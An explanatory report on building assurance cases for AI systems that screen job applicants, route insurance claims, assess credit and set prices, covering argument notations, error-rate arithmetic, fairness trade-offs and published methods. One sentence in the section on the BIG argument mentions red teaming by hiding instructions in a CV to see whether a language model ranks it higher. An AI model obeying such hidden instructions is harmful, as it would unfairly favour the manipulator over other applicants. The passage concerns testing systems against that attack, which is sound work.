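# Safety and assurance cases for AI that decides on jobs, insurance claims, credit and prices

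## What is an assurance case, and which decisions are at issue?

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors, oil platforms and railways, where people want reasons to trust a machine before they switch it on. Researchers and companies now write assurance cases for artificial intelligence too. AI systems that screen job applicants, sort insurance claims, assess credit or set prices might need one. When such a system fails, someone can lose a job offer, wait months for a payout or pay too much for a loan. Few organisations have published an assurance case for any of these four uses, so readers have to work out what one would look like largely from the general method.

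An assurance case is a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will do what it is meant to do in a particular use and setting. This definition comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Other assurance cases cover properties such as security. *E-LENS* (2025) extends the idea to an "AI ethics assurance case", an argument that a model meets a defined set of ethical requirements.

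An assurance case includes an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the claim it supports. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, contrasts this with standards that list the evidence a manufacturer must produce but leave the reasoning unstated. The guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, for instance, set 71 objectives for the most critical code but give no explicit reason why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. Decades of safe flights give reason to trust those guidelines. A new kind of system has no such record, so it needs an explanation of why the evidence is enough for the intended use. The British nuclear regulator tells its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2022) that evidence "has no value unless it is appropriately linked to a claim".

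### From reactors to AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, introducing site licences and a duty to produce a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, 2016). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. Licences under the 1965 Act still require them.

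Those early cases were narratives about a design and the thinking behind it. Rushby writes that in the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor whose emergency shutdown relied on computers, and found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They therefore required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. These arguments were still written in prose and were hard to follow. Three York researchers who studied industrial safety cases reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument.

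The method spread in response to disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Britain's railways followed in 1994, when they were privatised, and its Ministry of Defence in 1996. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for safety cases for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins. Since 2024 researchers have drafted safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to such cases in their safety policies.

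The worked example nearest to hiring or lending is an Australian safety case for software that evaluates companies' bids for government contracts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They explain that the older method is harder to apply to AI because nobody writes a full specification of what a trained model will do, its supplier may update it without the user's consent, and often there is no agreed right answer to test it against. When there is no agreed answer, they compare the system with a baseline, meaning the existing process, which is usually human.

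### The parts of a case

Suppose a bank uses software to read applicants' payslips and enter their monthly income on loan applications. The top claim of the bank's assurance case, the statement that the whole case exists to support, is that the software records income accurately enough for personal loans. Two smaller claims support it. The first is that the software reads at least 99 payslips in 100 correctly, and the second is that staff catch the worst misreadings before anyone decides on the loan. The evidence for the first is a test on 2,000 payslips that two clerks had typed up independently, and the evidence for the second is a month's log of corrections. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the top claim. Here, the argument is that if nearly all readings are right and staff catch the worst of the rest, few loan decisions will rest on a wrong income.

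Context specifies what the words in a claim cover, here version 4 of the software and payslips from British employers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends that every top claim name the model version, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. This advice suits a bank equally well. An assumption is a statement that the bank accepts as true without support, for example that next year's applicants will submit the same kinds of payslip.

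A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose the 2,000 payslips all came from loans that the bank had approved. People with irregular pay, whom the bank refuses more often, would hardly appear in the test, and the evidence would be weaker than its size suggests. Another defeater concerns the step from the test result to the claim. An overall error rate of 1 per cent is compatible with every error falling on agency workers. If they make up 5 per cent of applicants, the software would misread one in five of their payslips. The bank could test more agency payslips or narrow its claim to exclude them. If it does neither, it at least knows where the case is weak. Rushby recommends looking for defeaters at every step of a case, much as safety engineers look for hazards in a machine. Even when a case survives this search, the evidence makes the top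 claim likely but cannot make it certain.

Such a case can be drawn as a diagram in either of two notations. Claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, shows the three elements as linked shapes. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s, has a larger set of symbols. In GSN, the bank's claims would be rectangles, with the top claim above the two smaller ones and a parallelogram between them describing the reasoning. The payslip test and the log of corrections would be circles at the bottom, and the assumption about next year's payslips would be an oval marked "A". Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context and assumptions.

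Rushby finds the notations similar in form but different in emphasis. CAE users write more about why each step holds, while GSN users rely on the structure of the diagram. GSN authors may leave out the reasoning step where it seems obvious, which Rushby dislikes because two readers may fill the gap with different reasons. Neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC states of GSN. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that reviewers find it easier to check what a diagram contains than to notice what it omits.

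### Audits, assessments, model cards and certificates

Organisations that use AI on people often hold other documents about it, and these are easy to mistake for an assurance case.

A bias audit tests whether outcomes differ between groups. It usually reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer's software passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio doesn't measure whether the people who passed can do the job. An impact assessment lists a system's expected effects, risks and safeguards, but need not include an argument that the safeguards are sufficient. A model card is a developer's short description of a model's intended use, training data, test scores and known limits. The developer often writes it before anyone knows which employer or lender will use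 the model, or on whom. A certificate records that an outside body found that a product or organisation met a standard on a certain date. Any argument that the standard is good enough is left to the committee that wrote it.

All of these can go into an assurance case as evidence, but none of them includes an argument that the evidence is enough. An employer could have a clean bias audit, a full impact assessment, a model card and a certificate, and still be unable to tell an applicant why together they justify using this model for this job.

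### Consequential decisions

Only some uses of AI on people warrant this much documentation, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* offers a usable way to identify those that might. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it places duties on developers from 1 January 2027. It defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in a "covered domain". A different price or different terms also count if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. The covered domains are employment, education, housing, financial or lending services, health care, essential government services, and insurance, which explicitly includes underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims adjudication.

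The law applies even when software doesn't make the decision itself, as long as its output, such as a ranking, score or recommendation, is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that a recruiter only glances at can count if it changes who gets an interview.

The law covers only some of the systems that handle insurance claims or set prices. It excludes administrative routing and customer service triage that do not materially influence the outcome, as well as fraud prevention technologies. Software that puts windscreen claims in one queue and flood claims in another looks like routing. Software whose score decides which claimants wait six weeks for an investigation affects people far more, yet an insurer might well describe it as fraud prevention. Insurance premiums fall in a covered domain but mattress sales do not, so the law does not apply to a shop that charges each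 customer a different price for the same mattress. An organisation can still write an assurance case for a system that the law excludes.

The law also distinguishes the developer, who builds or sells a system, from the deployer, who uses it to make decisions. A bank that builds its own credit model is both in the ordinary sense, although Colorado does not count a firm as a developer if it builds only for internal use. The distinction matters for an assurance case because the developer knows what went into the model, while the deployer knows who applies and sets the cutoff score.

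### What the systems do, and to whom

In hiring, software reads CVs, scores tests or interviews, and ranks or rejects applicants. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, separates the software's assessment from the employer's decision to act on it. Capable applicants are at risk of never reaching a human interviewer. In insurance, software routes claims to quick payment, closer handling or a fraud inquiry. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a suit by two Black homeowners who allege that the American insurer State Farm scrutinised claims like theirs more closely because of race. State Farm admitted to using "almost two dozen" automated or rule-based tools to route claims and help spot possible fraud, but said that employees decide each claim individually. Honest claimants can be harmed by delay, refusal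 or suspicion.

Credit software estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the lender uses the estimate to approve or refuse the loan, or to set a limit or an interest rate. It can harm people who are refused a loan they would have repaid and people who are given a loan they cannot afford. Pricing software estimates what a customer will cost, or will pay, and sets the price accordingly. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) includes a survey scenario in which correcting one harm causes another. An imaginary insurer bases premiums on predicted heart disease, the model turns out to favour people with brown hair, and the correction leads the insurer to overcharge some low-risk applicants.

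### Counting errors

Much of the evidence about such systems consists of counts of right and wrong answers, which are easy to misinterpret. In an invented example, 1,000 people file insurance claims, 50 of them fraudulently, and software flags some for investigation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Honest | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
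| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all claimants who are fraudulent, 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of fraudulent claimants whom the software flags, 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom it wrongly flags, 95 out of 950, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are fraudulent, 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent. So about 70 per cent of the people flagged are honest, even though the software catches 80 per cent of fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of honest ones.

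The base rate does this. In symbols, with *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

If the same software were used in a line of insurance where 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, its precision would drop to about 7 per cent. Where 20 per cent are fraudulent, it would rise to 67 per cent. One insurer's precision figure is therefore a poor guide to another's. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The software in the table classifies 895 people in 1,000 correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly.

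The meaning of an error rate also depends on what the developer calls a positive. In fraud detection a positive is a claim flagged as fraudulent, and in credit it is usually a predicted default, so the false positive rate measures how often the software wrongly flags honest claimants or borrowers who would have repaid. In hiring a positive is often a recommended applicant, so a capable person whom the software rejects is a false negative. A supplier who then advertises a low false positive rate is describing the employer's risk of a bad hire and leaving out the applicant's risk of being wrongly rejected.

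## What should the case claim when the harm is a wrong or unfair decision?

The bank in the payslip example could check its software against the payslips. A lender deciding whom to lend £5,000, or an employer deciding whom to interview, usually has nothing comparable to check against, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay and rejected candidates never do the job. Some applicants will also lose out however good the software is, so it matters whether they lose for good reasons and whether the mistakes keep falling on the same people. Whoever writes the case therefore has to decide early what its top claim should be. The main options are that the system is lawful, fair enough, no worse than the present process, or ethically acceptable overall.

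### Four possible top claims

A lender that claims its system is lawful must list the laws that apply and show that the system complies with each. Outsiders can check this, and a lender could hardly defend an unlawful system on other grounds. But the claim leaves out every harm that the law permits. Lee and colleagues include compliance in their classification of safety arguments, and their example has a second premise that no system that follows the rules poses an unacceptable risk. Few laws on credit or insurance could support that premise. Colorado's exemption for fraud prevention, for instance, would let an insurer comply fully and still keep honest claimants waiting.

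A claim that a system is "fair enough" needs a measure of fairness and a limit on how far groups may differ, but it doesn't cover whether the decisions are good. Software that wrongly refuses 40 per cent of creditworthy men and 40 per cent of creditworthy women treats the sexes equally but makes too many wrong decisions to be useful. Developers can also game the measures. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that adds one woman to the shortlist for every man, which evens out the selection rates but leaves the biased model unchanged.

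A claim that the new process is "no worse than the present process" requires measurements of both, and it doesn't establish whether the present process is any good.

The widest claim is that the system is "ethically acceptable overall". Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, say that a system meets this standard if the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it" in the intended setting. The lender would have to identify everyone affected and what each group gains and risks. This claim leaves little out, but a reader may struggle to say what evidence would refute it.

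A case can make all four claims, with the broad one at the top and the other three supporting it. This is probably the best arrangement for lending and hiring, because the narrower claims give the broad one testable support. However, the claims about fairness and about the present process need careful wording.

### Why "fair" needs a definition

In 2016 ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that when two groups reoffend at different rates, ratings that are equally reliable for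 both must produce unequal errors. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

The same arithmetic applies to loans. Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who would default, and suppose that the software flags likely defaulters. The share of the group whom it flags correctly is *p* times the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who would repay, 1 − *p*, gives

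false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

Now take two invented groups of 1,000 applicants, with precision and the true positive rate both at 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

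A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a creditworthy applicant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. If the lender adjusts the software so that the false positive rate is 10 per cent in both groups and the true positive rate stays at 80 per cent, precision rises to 89 per cent in group A and falls to 67 per cent in group B, where a third of the people flagged would have repaid. The lender cannot make all three figures equal across the groups unless the software never flags a creditworthy applicant.

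*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result about three fairness conditions for risk scores. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a 30 per cent risk, about 30 per cent default. The average score of people who will default must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who will repay. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Settling for approximate fairness doesn't help much, because nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies no matter who or what produces the scores, so a lender that went back to human loan officers would face the same conflict.

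A top claim that is only "the system is fair" therefore can't mean that the system passes every reasonable test. The case has to name a measure, explain why it was chosen, and disclose how the system performs on the measures that weren't chosen. Kaas and colleagues complain that the developer of COMPAS has withheld from the public its reasons for preferring some measures to others. An assurance case is a natural place to give those reasons.

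The choice should depend on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone flagged gets the same extra penalty. Among people with the same actual outcome, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in how often each group is flagged. Suppose a flag adds £300 to the cost of a loan, and 20% of creditworthy applicants in group A are flagged but only 5% in group B. Creditworthy applicants then pay an average of £60 extra in group A and £15 in group B. If the lender uses the same flag to offer free budgeting advice, the gap hardly matters. A lender that refuses or surcharges flagged applicants therefore has a strong reason to put the false positive rate in its claim. The claim might read: "Among applicants who would repay, refusal rates differ by no more than three percentage points between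 any two groups listed in this case." The lender would then have to report and defend the resulting difference in precision.

### Comparison with the present process

The Australian tender case relied on a baseline because no bid has a correct score. Two officials used to score each bid independently, and Lee and colleagues tested a process in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Across 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0 per cent for two humans and 2.8 per cent for a human and the model. The developers chose not to train the system on past scores because it might then have agreed with the officials merely by imitating them.

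The method addresses a practical question, because the alternative to new software is usually the organisation's current process. It also makes the organisation examine that process, perhaps for the first time.

But consistency is weak evidence that decisions are right, since two reviewers who both mark down small firms can agree perfectly. Lee and colleagues considered adding an argument that the human process was a proper standard of comparison, but decided against it because procurement rules already accepted that process. That reason may be enough for government tenders, but it isn't enough for a lender whose past decisions are in dispute.

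A claim that a new process is "no worse" than the human one needs a limit on the difference between their inconsistency rates. The tender study instead applied its 5 per cent limit to the new process's own rate, which was 2.8 per cent. A rate of 4.5 per cent would also have passed, despite being half as high again as the human rate of 3.0 per cent. The observed difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than half a tender across 200 tenders.

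A biased baseline is a more serious problem. Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants with permanent jobs and 25 per cent of creditworthy agency workers. Software that refuses 9 and 24 per cent would be better for both groups, so the claim "no worse than the present process" would be true. But the software would still refuse creditworthy agency workers more than twice as often, and the bank would now have an assurance case that appears to justify the difference.

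The baseline is often unknown. An employer that never followed up the people it rejected can't say how many of them would have done the job well. Porter and colleagues expect such baselines to be scarce. An employer could partly fill this gap before it switches to the AI by having pairs of recruiters assess the same few hundred applications without seeing each other's verdicts. That would show how much the decisions depend on who reads the application, though not which recruiter was right. Whatever the baseline, the case should make the comparison separately for each group and add a limit on errors that doesn't depend on how the old process performed.

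### The principles-based pattern, applied to a lender

Porter and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable overall. They illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service, and the loan example here is adapted from theirs. The top goal is about the *use* of the system, because people can misuse even a well-designed system, and using a system well does not make up for an unethical design. A lender would specify the software version, the type of loan and the applicants it covers.

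One goal is that the system benefits identified groups. For each benefit, the lender states what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to the people who receive it, and how the lender will monitor it. For example, applicants might get an answer in minutes, and the lender might have fewer defaults. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", so if the lender also hopes to approve more people with short credit histories, it needs evidence that this will happen.

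The goal on harm has the same structure, with severity in place of significance. The lender's hazards would include refusing people who would repay, lending to people who can't afford the loan, and leaking applicants' bank records. They would also include discrimination, which Porter and colleagues regard as an injustice even when it causes no further harm, but find more practical to treat alongside other hazards.

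A further goal is that the system does not unduly constrain people's autonomy. It should not manipulate or mislead them, it should respond to reasons they would endorse, and they should be able to give informed consent or opt out. Porter and colleagues mention hiring and credit scoring here because such systems may judge people on arbitrary features they cannot control. A loan applicant could accept being judged on missed payments but reasonably object to being judged on her make of phone. The pattern also requires that people can physically stop a system that is going wrong. For a loan, the nearest equivalent is a way to halt a refusal before it takes effect.

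Each of these goals produces a table showing who gains, who bears risk or who loses control. The justice goal, which directly supports the top claim, combines these tables. The lender must first remove unacceptable combinations of roles: no group may bear only risk, anyone who bears risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If creditworthy agency workers get more refusals while everyone else gets cheaper loans, the lender must change the model, offer those workers a different assessment or find another remedy. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that a lender that can't do this should not deploy the system. The lender next checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a panel that includes affected people or their representatives discusses what remains.

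Transparency supports all the other goals. It requires information that is sufficient, true, relevant and clear to the person receiving it. An applicant needs the main reasons for a refusal, while an auditor needs to know why the lender chose its cutoff score.

The pattern is good at exposing a bad distribution that an average would hide, but it is weaker on measurement. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that how to measure non-financial benefits, non-physical harms and constraints on autonomy is still an open question. Two lenders could therefore fill in the same template and reach opposite answers.

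### The BIG argument, applied to an employer

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the principles-based pattern as one of four connected arguments. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the argument weighs safety against other values, connects technical claims to social and ethical ones, and uses established safety practice, such as deriving requirements from hazards. In another hypothetical example, an employer uses a language model to rank CVs for warehouse supervisor jobs.

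The ethics argument would deal with trade-offs. For example, the employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to test for racial bias, but some applicants would rather not disclose it. If the employer makes the question voluntary, it has to explain in the argument why it chose that option and why those affected could accept it.

The system safety argument covers the whole process around the model. The main hazard in that process might be that a capable applicant never reaches a recruiter. The employer would argue that its controls keep this risk low, perhaps because recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked CVs and can report a problem if they find good candidates.

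The argument about the purpose-specific model covers software trained and tested for one task. It would justify the test data and the performance requirements, for example by showing that the test CVs resemble those that warehouse applicants send. The argument about the general-purpose model covers the underlying language model, which its developer didn't build specifically for this employer. Evidence would come from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a CV to see whether the CV ranks higher.

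The links between these arguments matter as much as their contents. Habli and colleagues give the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. One clinical hazard is that it will needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure, and the technical objective is therefore to penalise the model for doing so in training. An employer could do the same with career breaks. If the hazard is that the model marks down people who took time off to raise children, the test set must contain enough of their CVs to detect this, and the result must feed back into the claim about capable applicants.

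The BIG argument is an imperfect fit for hiring. Habli and colleagues present it as an argument about safety, and they want to avoid sacrificing values like fairness to safety without justification. In hiring, an unfair rejection is itself the hazard. Most readers would associate "safe" with injuries, even if an employer stretched the word to cover unfair rejections. It is clearer to make ethical acceptability the top claim and use the BIG structure underneath, which also agrees with Porter and colleagues' view that safety is a part of ethics. The BIG argument then adds detail on how the model and the staff around it produce the harm, which Porter and colleagues' pattern treats only briefly.

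### Who decides how much harm is acceptable?

If nobody else decides how to balance wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals, the lender does so when it sets the cutoff. It loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults but only some interest when it turns away a good customer, so it has reason to be stricter than applicants would like. Experts don't necessarily agree on the right balance either. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Because such estimates vary so widely, choosing the cutoff is largely a value judgement.

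Porter and colleagues would give the decision to the panel described above. Its members move back and forth between ethical principles, their judgements about the particular case, and technical, financial and legal facts, adjusting the proposal until everyone can endorse it. John Rawls, the philosopher who made this procedure famous, also proposed that people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that a real panel could do this, and prefer T. M. Scanlon's idea that the parties look for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. They also want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion honest.

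Whether a benefit to most people can offset harm to a few depends partly on who bears the harm. Suppose new software gives 10,000 applicants faster answers but wrongly refuses 100 of them who would have got loans before. If those 100 are scattered unpredictably, every applicant faced the same 1 per cent risk in return for a faster answer, and many might accept that bargain. But if 80 of the 100 come from the 500 agency workers in the pool, an agency worker's risk is 16 per cent and everyone else's is about 0.2 per cent. The total harm is the same, but the agency workers now have a strong reason to reject the system.

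The pattern would catch this only if somebody had listed agency workers as a group, because applicants as a whole gain from the software. So the choice of groups can decide the outcome, and a lender should look for groups in its error data as well as in the usual legal categories.

A deeper objection is that "tolerable risk" is the wrong idea. Engineers reduce a risk as far as is reasonable and accept the remainder. But according to the objection, rejecting someone because of her race wrongs her and is intolerable however rarely it happens. The base rates are suspect too. Unlike metal fatigue, a group's default rate can depend on lending policy, and it may be high partly because lenders have charged the group's members more. Porter and colleagues themselves leave open whether discrimination and economic exclusion have tolerable levels, and if so what they are.

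One reply is that the lender could divide the claim, stating without exception that it does not use race to decide and setting a numerical limit only for honest errors of prediction. This helps, although a postcode can stand in for race so closely that it becomes hard to distinguish using race from making an honest error. Another reply is that every process makes mistakes, and a lender that declines to state an acceptable level of error still sets one when it chooses its cutoff. Writing the level down at least lets people contest it. Porter and colleagues can also reply that their justice goal can block a system however large its total benefit.

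These replies answer the objection to weighing injustice like any other harm. But they don't provide a number, and the panel may not agree on one. If everyone must be able to endorse the result, a single member with a serious complaint can delay the software. The bank would then keep relying on its loan officers, whose mistakes it may never have counted.

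## How is the argument built, step by step?

A top claim such as "this ranking is ethically acceptable" is too broad to test directly. Someone has to break it into smaller claims that evidence could settle, and explain why those claims together are enough. Several research groups have published methods for doing this. All work down from a broad goal to evidence, but they get the smaller claims from different places, such as examples of unfair outcomes, the stages of a project or an analysis of hazards.

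### From examples to tests

In *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), Hauer, Adler and Zweig adapt acceptance test-driven development to fairness, using software that screens job applications as their running example. In this practice, the participants, usually a customer, a developer and a tester, agree on examples of how the software should behave and turn them into tests before anyone writes the program. For fairness, Hauer and colleagues add lawyers, data scientists and ethicists, and consider it especially important to invite members of the groups that might suffer discrimination.

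The group first collects situations that someone might see as unfair. For the invented employer from the last section, which ranks CVs for warehouse supervisor jobs, a member might describe a capable woman who took two years off to raise a child and was ranked too low for any recruiter to read her CV. The group writes this down in a fixed form that newcomers can follow: given two CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, when the software ranks them, then they end up within five places of each other.

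Next, the group sorts the examples by the fairness measure that could detect them. Computer scientists have proposed about 20 such measures. The career-break example requires a test on pairs of altered CVs, while a complaint that the software overlooks capable women in general requires a comparison of rejection rates. If no measure can detect a situation, the group records that. It then decides how far each measure can go before the decisions count as unacceptable. The system must be able to meet all these thresholds at once, so the group can't demand equality on every measure when base rates differ.

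The make-up of the test data can determine whether a system passes. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of capable applicants from a majority group and 30 per cent from a minority group. If the test covers 900 capable applicants from the majority and 100 from the minority, the overall error rate is 12 per cent. If it covers 500 from each, the rate is 20 per cent. With a limit of 15 per cent, the software would pass the first test and fail the second. Hauer and colleagues therefore suggest that a team may need two thresholds, one for a sample that resembles the real applicants and one for a sample with groups of equal size. Reporting each group's error rate separately would show the problem more directly.

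Hauer (2024), in *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, writes that one can hardly expect stakeholders to name thresholds, although the people writing the tests need exact ones. An employer could help by expressing each proposed limit as a number of people, so that those without statistical training can debate whether it is too high. For example, if 1,000 capable men and 1,000 capable women apply, a gap of three percentage points in wrongful rejection rates means that the software wrongly rejects 30 more women than men.

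### Why passing the tests should be enough

The tests become part of an assurance case when the group adds its reasons for thinking that they suffice. For the job-application system, the argument has this structure:

- The main claim is that the system is fair enough, which here means fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. Notes beside it describe the situation and list the assumptions behind the argument.
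- Two sub-claims concern the choice of fairness measures. They let a reader see how the group meant to choose and check that it followed that process. The claim that it followed the process splits into smaller claims, which rest on evidence.
- Other sub-claims state that the system passes the tests.
- The remaining sub-claims state that the conditions behind the tests still hold. For example, nobody has published a new fairness measure that the group ought to consider, and the known conflicts between measures have not changed.

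The goal is the weakest part of this example. An applicant who never learns why the software ranked her low is unlikely to sue, so a company can face few lawsuits and still treat many people unfairly. An employer could keep the structure and replace the goal with one of the wider claims discussed earlier. The argument also depends on the group having thought of the right examples.

Hauer and colleagues also acknowledge that two groups following the method may reach different results, and that the method can't settle what fairness is. They consider a system free of discrimination impossible in principle, and aim instead for an acceptable level of risk. They would also examine the whole hiring process, since recruiters can make unfair decisions even with a fair ranking of applicants.

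### Deriving claims from the stages of a project

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has developed a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance and free software for building the cases. The method grew out of *Ethical Assurance*, in which Burr and Leslie (2021) objected that audits and similar checks arrive "a moment too late" to shape how a team works. They want affected people to take part, because this gives a case moral legitimacy and helps to answer suspicions of "ethics washing", a display of ethics for appearances' sake.

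Burr and Leslie describe a six-step procedure from safety engineering, which the invented employer could apply as follows. First, it states a goal claim, that the ranking is fair to capable applicants. Second, it adds context, such as which jobs the claim covers and what counts as capable. Third, it chooses a strategy for supporting the goal, perhaps going through each stage at which unfairness could enter. Fourth, it explains why those stages cover everything. Fifth, it turns the strategy into specific claims, which the Turing method calls property claims because each describes a property of the system or project that helps achieve the goal. Sixth, it attaches evidence to those claims.

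Kaas and colleagues divide a project into three stages (design, development and deployment) with four parts each, running from the first plans to updating or withdrawing the model. Their example is software that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The claim that it "does not discriminate against patients" is too vague to test, so they narrow it to marginalised subgroups of patients and keep narrowing until evidence can support each claim directly.

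Going through the stages raises questions that a test of the finished model could miss. The developers of the diabetes software selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records, and used the 20 pieces of information that appeared most often. A claim about the data would need evidence that the patients they kept resemble those they left out. The method also covers people other than the patients, such as clinicians, who may lose skills by relying too much on the software. Recruiters could lose skills in the same way.

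The evidence can be a calculation or a document. Kaas and colleagues suggest that meeting transcripts could support a claim that a suitably diverse team designed the software. The transcripts are weaker evidence that the team's diversity made the software fairer, so a good case would also record what the team changed after those meetings.

### Deriving claims from hazards

*E-LENS*, by two researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, starts with a loss that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as losing the ability to explain a decision, and looks for its causes. A wrong explanation could lead to that loss, and one possible cause of a wrong explanation is that the developers generated it from unsuitable data. The resulting requirement is that the developers evaluate the explanations on data that resemble the real inputs. A tester can check this without looking inside the model.

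In hiring, a wrong explanation might tell an applicant that she lacked a forklift licence when the software had marked her down for a career break. Unlike an ordinary checklist, an assurance case records the reason for each requirement, so a reader can see which harm would become more likely if the employer dropped that requirement.

### Attaching evidence to the claims

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) extends the Turing method. A team with varied expertise first agrees on the goal and the claims. Software then collects evidence from automatic tests and from documents that developers already keep, such as model cards and similar descriptions of data sets.

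They tried this on FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use these labels to help decide where to invest, so a model that misclassifies news from some regions could contribute to a lack of investment there. The goal was to treat the Global South and the Global North fairly, and one supporting claim was that the model is fair and accurate across regions.

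FinBERT had a reported accuracy of 0.88 on its original data. On a set of Indian financial news with 8,987 items in each of three categories, its accuracy was only 0.57, where guessing would score about 0.33. Three standard measures of group fairness still showed no significant difference between groups. This is possible because a model can do equally badly for every group. An employer that buys software developed abroad could similarly get good impact ratios from a model that misreads most local CVs.

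The drop in accuracy doesn't prove regional bias either. The Indian data set lacked key information about how its creators collected it and whom it represented, and its labels may follow different rules from the original labels. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues let the development team decide how to deal with such gaps.

They also examined one news item that reported a 97 per cent fall in new car registrations, in line with falls across Europe. The model classified it as positive with 100 per cent confidence. Replacing "Europe" with other regions, such as Asia or Africa, didn't change the classification, so they treated the mistake as a problem of reliability, not fairness. Removing a sentence containing the figure 1.68 million changed the classification to negative. Testing a single example this way can suggest why a model goes wrong, but not how often.

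### Choosing a type of argument

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies before designing their framework. They found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing whether the baseline was acceptable. Many did not specify how independent or recent the evidence had to be, and at most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after launch.

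The framework has three types of claim. An assertion-based claim is that the system is acceptably safe, or at least as safe as something else. A constrained claim limits this to certain conditions, such as CVs in English for warehouse jobs. A capability-limited claim concerns what the system cannot do; an employer might claim that its software has no access to applicants' social media accounts.

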